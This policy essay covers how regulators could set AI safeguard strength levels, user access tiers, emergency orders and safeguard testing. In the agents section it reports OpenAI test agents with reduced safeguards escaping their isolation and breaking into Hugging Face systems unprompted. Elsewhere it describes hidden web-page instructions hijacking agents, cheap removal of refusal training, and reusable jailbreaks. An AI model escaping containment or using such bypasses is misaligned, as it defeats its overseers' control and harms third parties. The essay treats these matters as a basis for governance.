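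Unlike an overflowing tank, though, an attacker can study the shutdown system and try again. The failure rates in IEC 61508 describe parts that break at random. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, so for software the standard relies mainly on recommended development methods, which become more demanding at higher levels. Even a scale built on probabilities needs lists of good practice for what engineers can't measure well.

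The US Department of Energy's hazard categories rank nuclear facilities by how far the serious effects of an accident could spread. At a category 1 facility, they could reach people outside the site. At category 2, they could spread across the site, and at category 3 they would stay close to the accident. The category depends largely on the amount of radioactive material. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in category 3 and 900 grams put it in category 2. The calculation excludes alarms, filters and other active safety systems. The operator then analyses possible accidents and proposes controls for the department to approve.

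A regulator could use the Energy Department's method to assign AI models to risk tiers, because testers can measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. If they tested it with the safeguards on, a strong classifier could put a dangerous model in a low tier, and the rule would then let the company weaken the classifier. The regulator could define the strength levels by bands of measured results, as IEC 61508 does, and add a limit on false blocks and a test against adaptive attackers. Biosafety-style lists of practices would suit monitoring and access checks, whose effects are harder to measure.

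Developers' current policies look most like biosafety levels. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied a package of refusal training, monitoring classifiers, action against accounts, and identifiers for traffic from other companies' software. A regulator can see from such a package which safeguards are present, but not how many attacks they stop.

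### Two proposals for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal from November, calls for a common government scale of AI hazards. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect.

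The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. These would provide a way to grade danger and a list of safeguards, but no measure of how well the safeguards work. Biosafety levels don't need such a measure because a self-closing door works much the same in every laboratory, whereas two companies' classifiers can differ enormously in how well they work. The two scales also run in opposite directions, since biosafety level 4 is the strictest and hazard category 1 is the most dangerous. The agencies would have to choose one direction to avoid the confusion that cloud providers have created with "high" and "low".

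Six months is probably enough to define hazard levels, since the agencies can start from developers' existing thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities, but it is very little time to build a test of safeguards that works across companies. The agencies could publish the hazard levels first, with provisional lists of safeguards, and add measured minimum strengths later. They would also have to decide whether to sort users into tiers, which the proposal does not discuss.

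Other governments are working on grading too. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks. A company operating in both countries could end up with two scales whose levels don't correspond.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) focuses on who may have access to a system. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, has identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, with full records kept.

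Four ratings from 1 to 3 decide a system's tier. They cover its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). The highest rating wins:

*T* = max(*T_C*, *T_A*, *T_D*, *T_S*)

A tutoring agent built on a frontier model might rate 3 for capability, 2 for autonomy, and 1 for both its field and its use. Its tier is the highest of these ratings, max(3, 2, 1, 1) = 3, so a company can't get a frontier model into tier 1 by calling it a tutor. Until a developer has shown that a system is safe, the system gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves up a tier.

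The highest-rating rule is cautious but coarse. It would have put Fable 5 in tier 3 and closed it to the public, even though most of what people asked it had nothing to do with weapons. Toh and Jain assign a tier to the whole system, while a classifier can block virology questions and still allow mathematics ones. Their approach makes more sense for systems whose safeguards can't separate subjects reliably, or whose strongest available setting is still too weak. The paper doesn't specify the scores that separate the tiers, so a regulator would have to set them.

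### How OpenAI and Anthropic sort users

Both companies already offer looser safeguards to some users. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber to keep safeguards from obstructing legitimate security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Individuals could apply by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission remained forbidden. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for such access on the grounds that AI has given defenders a temporary advantage, which they should use to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools.

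Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". The program was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services. Security teams have a separate Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the models on which they can apply for advanced capabilities.

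Vetting an organisation for one use need not loosen the safeguards on others. IntuitionLabs reported that Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use, still restricted dual-use biology by default. This is a sensible principle for a regulator to copy. A bank's security team may have good reasons to study malware, but that doesn't show it needs help with biological viruses.

### One model, three users

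Suppose a regulator has tested a model with its safeguards off and found that it could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon or attacking a network. The model goes into the top tier for biology and cybersecurity, and the default safeguard strength is high in the dangerous parts of both subjects. A member of the public, a verified biologist developing a vaccine, and a hospital then want access. These are the minimum levels they might get.

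| Subject | General user | Verified biologist | Hospital staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, symptoms and lab results | Low | Low | Low |
| Virology | High | Medium | High |
| Toxicology | High | High | Medium |
| Making or spreading a weapon | High | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | High | High | High |

The general user keeps the defaults. Low strength is enough for coursework and symptoms because a harmful request that the safeguard misses there is unlikely to give an attacker much help. The biologist gets a looser level for virology, which the vaccine requires, but not for toxicology. The hospital needs a looser level for toxicology but not for virology. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may have to ask how a toxin works, and a fallback to a weaker model could give a worse answer when time is short.

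The hospital's level should depend on which part of the hospital is asking. If the hospital also runs a chatbot for patients on its website, anyone can use it, so the chatbot should have the same levels as a general user. The looser level for toxicology should require a staff login. The hospital's network defenders could apply separately for a looser cybersecurity level.

Keeping the safeguard against weapons work at high for everyone is harder than it looks in the table, because a medium safeguard for virology will let through some harmful requests that look like ordinary research. Developers have to catch some of these through monitoring, for instance by looking for a series of requests that makes no sense for a vaccine project. This is easier when the developer knows what the project is.

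### When the access check is wrong

An access check makes the same two kinds of error as a classifier. It lets in some people who intend harm and turns away some who don't.

Suppose 10,000 people apply as biologists, and ten of them want to make a weapon. The check rejects nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants, or about 500 people. Rejected applicants stay at the high strength level, where the example classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Assume also that each of the ten makes one harmful request and each honest biologist asks 1,000 questions a year. The results then depend heavily on the level that successful applicants get.

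| Level for successful applicants | Expected harmful requests answered | False blocks per honest successful applicant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| High (no trusted access) | 0.10 | 50 |
| Medium | 0.19 | 5 |
| Low | 0.39 | 0.5 |

Even when a check catches 90% of dangerous applicants, moving successful applicants to low almost quadruples the expected number of harmful answers. Nearly all of the increase comes from the one dangerous person who got through. Medium removes 90% of the false blocks and adds less than a third as much danger as low. A regulator could therefore start newly verified users at medium and allow low only after they have a record of legitimate use.

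The real effect of trusted access may be better or worse than this. Verified users have given their names, which should deter some from misuse and makes the rest easier to trace. But a dangerous user can make more than one request. Approvals also go out of date as people change jobs or lend their accounts, so they should expire. People who lie to get a looser tier are a separate problem, because they adapt to whatever the check requires.

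### Small and foreign institutions

Some honest applicants will be wrongly rejected more often than others. A four-person laboratory in Nairobi may work as carefully as a large American university but lack its compliance office, recognisable name and staff who can fill in forms. When Mythos 5 returned in June, access went first to a set of US organisations. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that a broad middle tier reduces this concentration but doesn't eliminate it.

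Invitation-only programmes make the problem worse because an outsider can't find out what it would take to qualify. Biosafety levels are fairer because their requirements are public. A small laboratory knows what to build, even if it can't always afford it. A regulator could similarly require developers to publish their criteria, give reasons for rejections and decide within a deadline. It could also let a national health agency or a recognised research funder vouch for laboratories the developer has never heard of.

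Some applicants would still be excluded. A developer in California may have no good way to check an employer's letter from a country where it has no staff, and some governments run weapons programmes through civilian laboratories. The medium level could be useful for applicants whose identity is clear but whose institution is hard to check.

### Agents that act for other people

User tiers depend on the developer knowing who is asking, and agents make that much harder to know. A verified biologist's agent might read a web page with hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent might pass part of its work to another company's agent, or an operator might use one verified account to serve thousands of unknown customers. In each case, the request arrives with the biologist's or operator's permissions, although someone else may have shaped it.

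A cautious rule would give each request the strictest level that applies to anyone who contributed instructions. A public chatbot run by a verified laboratory would then get the level for general users. The rule is hard to apply to web pages, because an agent may read hundreds during one task, and treating every page's author as an anonymous user would cancel the looser level almost at once. A more practical rule would limit the looser level to a named task and restore the default when the task ends or the agent starts doing something else.

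An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody told them to target the company. The users were OpenAI's own staff, who would pass any access check. Toh and Jain count autonomy separately for this reason, so a system that can act for long periods without supervision or acquire its own resources moves towards their top tier even if its other abilities are modest. A regulator could require tighter isolation and monitoring whenever an agent runs at a looser safeguard level, however trustworthy the user is.

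### Open-weight models

A regulator can't enforce any of these levels on a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can run it without the classifier. Refusal training is part of the weights and takes a little more work to remove. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team that year did something similar with only about 100 training examples, and a third found that further training on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

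These experiments used older models, and developers may have since made safety training harder to remove. But a developer that relied on such improvements would need to show that its safeguards survive further training by a determined attacker, which is the test Toh and Jain recommend for open-weight releases. Attackers can also remove safeguards through the retraining services that some companies offer for hosted models, but there the provider can at least notice the attempt and close the account.

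For an open-weight model, the regulator has to decide on the strength level before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among its ten gaps. If a tier requires a medium or high level that has to survive tampering, the requirement in effect bans developers from publishing the weights of models in that tier until someone finds a way to make safeguards that do.

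Such a ban would take away the benefits of open weights, which let hospitals keep patients' data on their own computers, let researchers repeat each other's experiments, and let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. The tier should therefore depend on what the model can do without safeguards, and weak models should stay open, as they do in Toh and Jain's tier 1. The regulator would also have to revisit the levels for hosted models as open ones improve. Toh and Jain expect some developers to publish powerful weights whatever the rules are. Once a freely available model can give the same dangerous help, a strict level on a hosted model mostly inconveniences honest users.

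## Deciding who may set and change the level

A regulator needs the legal power to impose its tiers and strength levels, and to tighten a setting when a new jailbreak appears. So far, legislatures have mostly left both decisions to the companies. None of the main frontier AI laws in the European Union or the United States fixes a strength level for a safeguard, though some let officials push a company towards a stricter one.

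### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes how the EU's law sorts uses of AI, such as marking exams or screening job applications, into four levels of risk. These levels don't measure the strength of a safeguard. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it lets the Commission designate smaller models too. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce the systemic risks they find, but the Act gives no figure for how much.

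The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories promise safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The Code suggests filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. But each company defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, then justifies those choices to the Commission. "Sufficiently robust" has the same weakness as New Zealand's "adequate resistance" to moisture, because two companies could both sign the Code and run classifiers of very different strength.

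The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add mitigations. It can also restrict the model or take it off the market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

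These powers could produce a binding setting indirectly. Suppose the Commission's testers find that a chatbot's classifier misses 30% of harmful biology requests, and the company offers to run it at a stricter threshold. The Act lets the Commission make that offer binding. The setting would then bind only that company, and a competitor with an equally weak classifier could keep its existing threshold until the Commission investigated it too.

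Britain has no comparable statute. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from a House of Commons committee, listed ten gaps, including the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release. After such a release, none of the powers described here can be applied to the model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the thinking behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. This approach should avoid locking in bad rules now and produce evidence that helps legislators write better ones later.

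SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force. If a developer's plan commits it to a strict biology classifier, the developer would break the law by quietly loosening that classifier. But it can rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can enforce the level a company has chosen but can't raise it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. New York gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, and Illinois requires outside audits. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals had failed, while laws close to existing industry practice had passed. One that failed was the "kill switch" in California's earlier SB 1047, which would have required developers to be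 able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and none of the newer state bills CSIS examined includes that requirement.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill resembles the lightest form of mandate, which requires only that settings exist, but its controls apply to the whole model. A company could comply and still be unable to tighten its virology filter without also restricting mathematics.

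Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks this approach omits the most important requirement, that a developer's safety practices be adequate for the risks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (Haykel and Kimball), written before the bills of late 2026, argued that no existing law or current proposal required this. That is a fair description of the state laws but a little harsh on the EU, which does impose a duty to reduce systemic risk, although nobody has quantified it. The paper also noted that each of the three leading developers had retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the previous two years. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

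Developers already test biology classifiers well enough for a regulator to set a provisional minimum level and revise it. Ziosi and co-authors reasonably point out that regulators still lack evidence, and waiting makes sense for safeguards that nobody knows how to test.

### Export controls as a stopgap

The strongest power the US government has used over a model's safeguards came from an export law. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June through an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a licence to supply a particular item to particular people. The department doesn't have to publish a proposal or invite comments first, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its decisions from most of the usual court review.

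An export control is quick to impose but a poor way to set safeguards, because it only decides who may receive a technology. It includes no scale of safeguard strength, no test that a company can pass to get the restriction lifted, and no duty to consider the biologists and programmers who lose access. The government can still bargain over safeguards while the restriction is in force, but outsiders can't see what it asked for.

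The administration has since relied on similar informal pressure. Haykel and Kimball report that it also asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and they call the result a de facto licensing scheme. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published its framework, so the public did not know which models it covered. If that framework sets a minimum strength for safeguards, a company outside the arrangement cannot prepare for it.

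### Four American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals in Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the power over standards quite differently. A fourth text, which Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October, would give the government much less of that power.

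| Proposal | Who decides what is safe enough | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government, through binding safety standards | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator, through approval before each release | Regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Government, by blocking a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers and the evaluators they hire | Federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

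The SAFE AI Act is the natural place to set minimum strength levels, because it would require models to meet government standards. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsors describe it as a floor on which states could build. The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities, which is a far more intrusive power than adjusting a classifier. The act's weakness is that the power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, while most of the other provisions would take 18 months to take effect. During that period, the government could stop a model but could not yet tell its developer what standard to meet.

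The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before release. An agency that can refuse approval can require a particular level as a condition of granting it, even if no published rule does. That gives officials flexibility, but two companies could get different terms. The approach also works best before a launch. Fable 5's safeguards changed substantially in July and August without a new model, so the regulator would need authority over later changes too.

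The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed private verifiers would have judged whether the largest developers met that test, using measurements that the verifiers proposed and the Commerce Department approved. In practice, the verifiers' plans would have determined how strong protection had to be, even though the bill itself set no safety standard.

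Anthropic's draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from the executive branch, which had targeted the company. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording that would override state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

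The draft's threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Those figures are typical of American bills. The July FRONTIER Act used more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and CSIS found thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion throughout the state bills. The draft differs more in who has to be convinced and how quickly.

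Still, an attack on a hospital network that killed five people and cost $200 million would fall below the threshold, so no official could use such a power to tighten a cybersecurity classifier that let through attacks of that size. Because the threshold is defined by an outcome and a setting affects only the chance of that outcome, an official would also have to argue that a classifier's miss rate creates a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths. Nobody can measure misses in real traffic well.

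Another way to divide this power is to put AI companies under a duty of care, which Senate negotiators wanted to do in September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Judges and juries would then usually decide, after an injury, whether a company's setting had been reasonable. That would encourage caution without an official level, but the decisions would come too late for the first victims, and companies would learn the standard only gradually, through lawsuits.

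### How an emergency order would work

FRONTIER's July text has the most detailed emergency power. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, singled it out as unusual at the time. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover only certain users, purposes or access channels, and could depend on whether "specified safeguards" were in place.

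Those two words would allow nearly the strictest form of mandate. An order might forbid a company to answer virology questions from unverified users unless it ran its classifier at the high setting. The company would then either tighten the setting or stop answering. The Secretary could restrict a model but could not order a company to loosen its safeguards.

The bill sets a series of deadlines. If both sides used all the time available, the process would run as follows.

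| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

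The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a company's request to lift the order. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10 million per violation per day.

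A company generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, which could take 45 days. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar dispute could end before a judge could review it.

The June bypass probably would not have qualified. If Anthropic was right that it exposed only routine defensive work, the Secretary would have struggled to connect it to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's main piece of evidence, that weaker models could find the same flaws, would have been of limited help. The bill excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore couldn't rely on that exclusion merely by showing that a competitor's chatbot gave the same answer, which prevents the least careful developer from setting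 the standard for everyone.

The summary also describes the section as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out export controls for this purpose, though perhaps not for another stated purpose, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

### Slow rules and fast orders

American agencies normally make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments, answering the important ones and explaining the final version. A court can strike down the rule if the reasoning is poor. Comments on a proposed safeguard level would give officials information they would probably miss on their own. A toxicologist could show which harmless questions a setting blocks, and a small developer could explain why it can't afford the test.

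Federal rulemaking is too slow to keep up with changes to safeguards. The July FRONTIER Act gave the department 180 days for its first rules, which is fast for a federal agency. A rulemaking that began on the day Fable 5 launched and met that deadline would have ended on December 6. By then Anthropic had tightened the cybersecurity safeguards, loosened the biology ones and released two successor models.

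An order can take effect the same day, but the officials who write it have less information and hear from fewer people. Aviation regulators accept that trade-off in emergencies. In January 2024, a day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft until their operators had inspected them. The order worked because airlines and inspectors already agreed on how to inspect an aircraft. In June 2026, there was no agreed procedure for carrying out an order for "stronger safeguards" on AI.

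This suggests defining the levels through the slow process and choosing among them through the fast one. A rule, written after consultation, would define each level, the test that measures it and the largest share of harmless requests that a company may block. The proposed government scale of AI hazards would belong in this rule. An emergency order could then raise a named model's virology safeguards from medium to high for 45 days. Officials would choose from a short list of levels already examined in the consultation, and the company would know how to comply and how to prove it. Without such a list, officials would have to create the standard and apply it in the same emergency order.

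The Clean Air Act offers a way to bring in the courts sooner. If pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger, section 303 lets the EPA ask a court to stop it. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the EPA can issue its own order, which generally expires after 60 days unless the agency has gone to court by then. An AI version could shorten the 60 days to perhaps two weeks, since a safeguard order can make a product useless to some customers overnight. This would be faster than Anthropic's draft, which starts with the court, and would give companies more protection than the July FRONTIER Act. The judge should also have to weigh the danger of leaving the setting alone, a requirement Anthropic's draft omits.

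### Is a safeguard setting a restriction on speech?

A classifier given a list of forbidden topics will block whatever is on the list. If officials can order a company to run a stricter filter for nerve agents, the same system could filter criticism of a war or advice about abortion. Even if today's officials have good intentions, their successors would inherit the power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, named free expression as an issue to examine more closely in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act.

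American constitutional law supports this objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, and rejected the argument that a state may override them to achieve a better balance of views. A developer's choices about what its model will discuss look similar. Users also have an interest, since the Court has long recognised a right to receive information.

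The objection is stronger when the government acts before anyone has spoken. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down a system in which a board approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If a court applied that case to safeguard orders, the 45 days in the July FRONTIER Act would be hard to defend. Anthropic's draft would be much easier to defend, mainly because of its court-first design, which is the feature safety advocates dislike most.

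In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held, by two votes to one, that requiring a licence to export encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding.

On the other side, the Constitution protects people, and it is unclear whose speech a chatbot's answer is. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether decisions a company hands to an AI system express anyone's views. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if courts do protect it, they let governments regulate what words do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order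 barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A working exploit chain is more like that program than like a political pamphlet.

The government's best precedent may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But that law applied to people who knew which group they were helping. A classifier usually has no information about the person asking, and nearly everyone it blocks is innocent. A court might accept an order to block detailed instructions for making a pathogen but reject one to block discussion of virology.

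### Limiting the power to named catastrophes

Legislators can answer much of the objection by listing the dangers that justify an order. The July FRONTIER Act covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. An official who wanted to suppress criticism of the government would have to claim that the criticism could contribute to 50 deaths in one of these ways. The exclusion for publicly accessible information also helps. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

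The list has to be in the statute for this to work. If an agency could add topics by rule, the limit would depend on the agency's restraint. The list also has to be short. CSIS notes that the EU's list extends beyond weapons to societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, and filtering for manipulation requires examining political persuasion and deciding which kinds are acceptable. Manipulation may well be a serious danger, but an official who can change a setting overnight should not have control over that filter.

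Naming the danger in an order limits the grounds on which officials can act, but not how much a company blocks in response. Fable 5's biology safeguards were aimed at weapons but also blocked a question about giraffes. A company facing penalties of $10 million a day would have a strong reason to block too much, and the government could truthfully say it hadn't asked for that. An order therefore needs a limit on false blocks in the affected subject, as the draft performance standard did.

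Secrecy would undo most of these limits. The July FRONTIER Act required the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy within three days, while a user might spend 45 days talking to a more restricted model without knowing that the government had ordered the change. Officials may have to hide the details of a jailbreak, but they can publish the subject, the new level and the expiry date without helping an attacker. They should disclose informal requests in the same way. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech for the government, but nobody can bring such a case over a request they never hear about.

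The July bill also offered a hearing only to the developer. A developer may accept even an unlawful order for a stricter setting rather than fight the department that will review its next model. The virologists who lose access have more reason to object, so they should be able to challenge an order themselves.

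## Verifying that a safeguard is as strong as claimed

An order to move a classifier from medium to high does little if the company's high setting is weak or the company never switches it on. To check both, a regulator can write down exactly what the company claims, test the safeguard against that claim, confirm that customers get the tested setting, and keep checking as the safeguard and the attacks on it change.

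### Fixing the claim

Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Arguments like this are hard to settle unless the company has written down beforehand what its safeguards should stop.

Anthropic published such a description when Fable 5 returned in July, sorting cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, because Anthropic can't yet tell which users have permission to do this work. They block many low-risk dual uses as part of the safety margin, and should allow benign uses, such as fixing known flaws. A tester who gets Fable 5 to find a simple bug can use this list to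 tell that the request fell within the safety margin.

One of the boundaries changes as other models improve, even if no one edits the list. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so a result that counts as a failure in July could be acceptable by December.

A claim also has to cover how hard the attackers tried. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 predicted that the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That is more useful than "robust", but a regulator would still have to define "several days" and "top". A claim about a biology classifier might read:

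> With classifier version 14 at the high setting, the public chatbot gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 requests in the regulator's virology test and blocks at most 1 in 20 of the harmless ones.

The regulator should set the scoring rules too. When OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines a task may still be capable of it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, cites this as an example of a value judgment that looks like a technical detail. She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgments, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them. For a safeguard test, the list would include how to score a vague or partly harmful answer.

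### Test sets and the number of attempts

The simplest test is a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. It works well for comparing versions of a safeguard, because every version is tested on the same requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's score.

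On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. This comparison favors Astra, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran these tests without its classifiers, so the scores measure only the models' own refusals.

A safeguard's test results can depend heavily on who writes the test. In OpenAI's own biology evaluation, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97% of dual-use ones. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, it refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones. The two organisations probably chose requests of different difficulty and disagreed about which ones should be refused. If regulators required a score of 95% on harmful requests, Astra would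 pass on OpenAI's test and fail on SecureBio's, so the regulator should control the test.

The size of the test determines how strong a claim it can support. Suppose a safeguard misses a share *p* of harmful requests, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability that it stops all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does stop them all, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any miss rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the miss rate of roughly 3/*n*, which is the basis for the earlier figures of 300 and 30,000 requests.

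| Independent attempts with no misses | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 1,000 | Below about 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% |

A single miss in 1,000 attempts would raise the limit from about 0.3% to about 0.47%. Claims of very low miss rates also take a lot of work to test. If an expert takes ten minutes to write a request and grade the answer, 30,000 requests would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. AI systems can write and grade requests much faster, but a grader that mistakes one safe answer in 1,000 for a harmful one would report about 30 misses in 30,000 requests even if the safeguard were perfect. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) dealt with this by having three AI judges vote on every apparent miss.

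### Why adaptive attacks break the arithmetic

The 3/*n* rule fails when attempts resemble one another. Suppose testers try 20 jailbreak methods with 50 different wordings each. If the wording hardly matters, they have run about 20 independent tests instead of 1,000. A clean result would then show only that fewer than about 14% of similar methods are likely to work, a far weaker claim than a miss rate below 0.3%.

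Once an attacker finds a reusable jailbreak, the miss rate for that attacker could jump from 0.3% to nearly 100% in an afternoon, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

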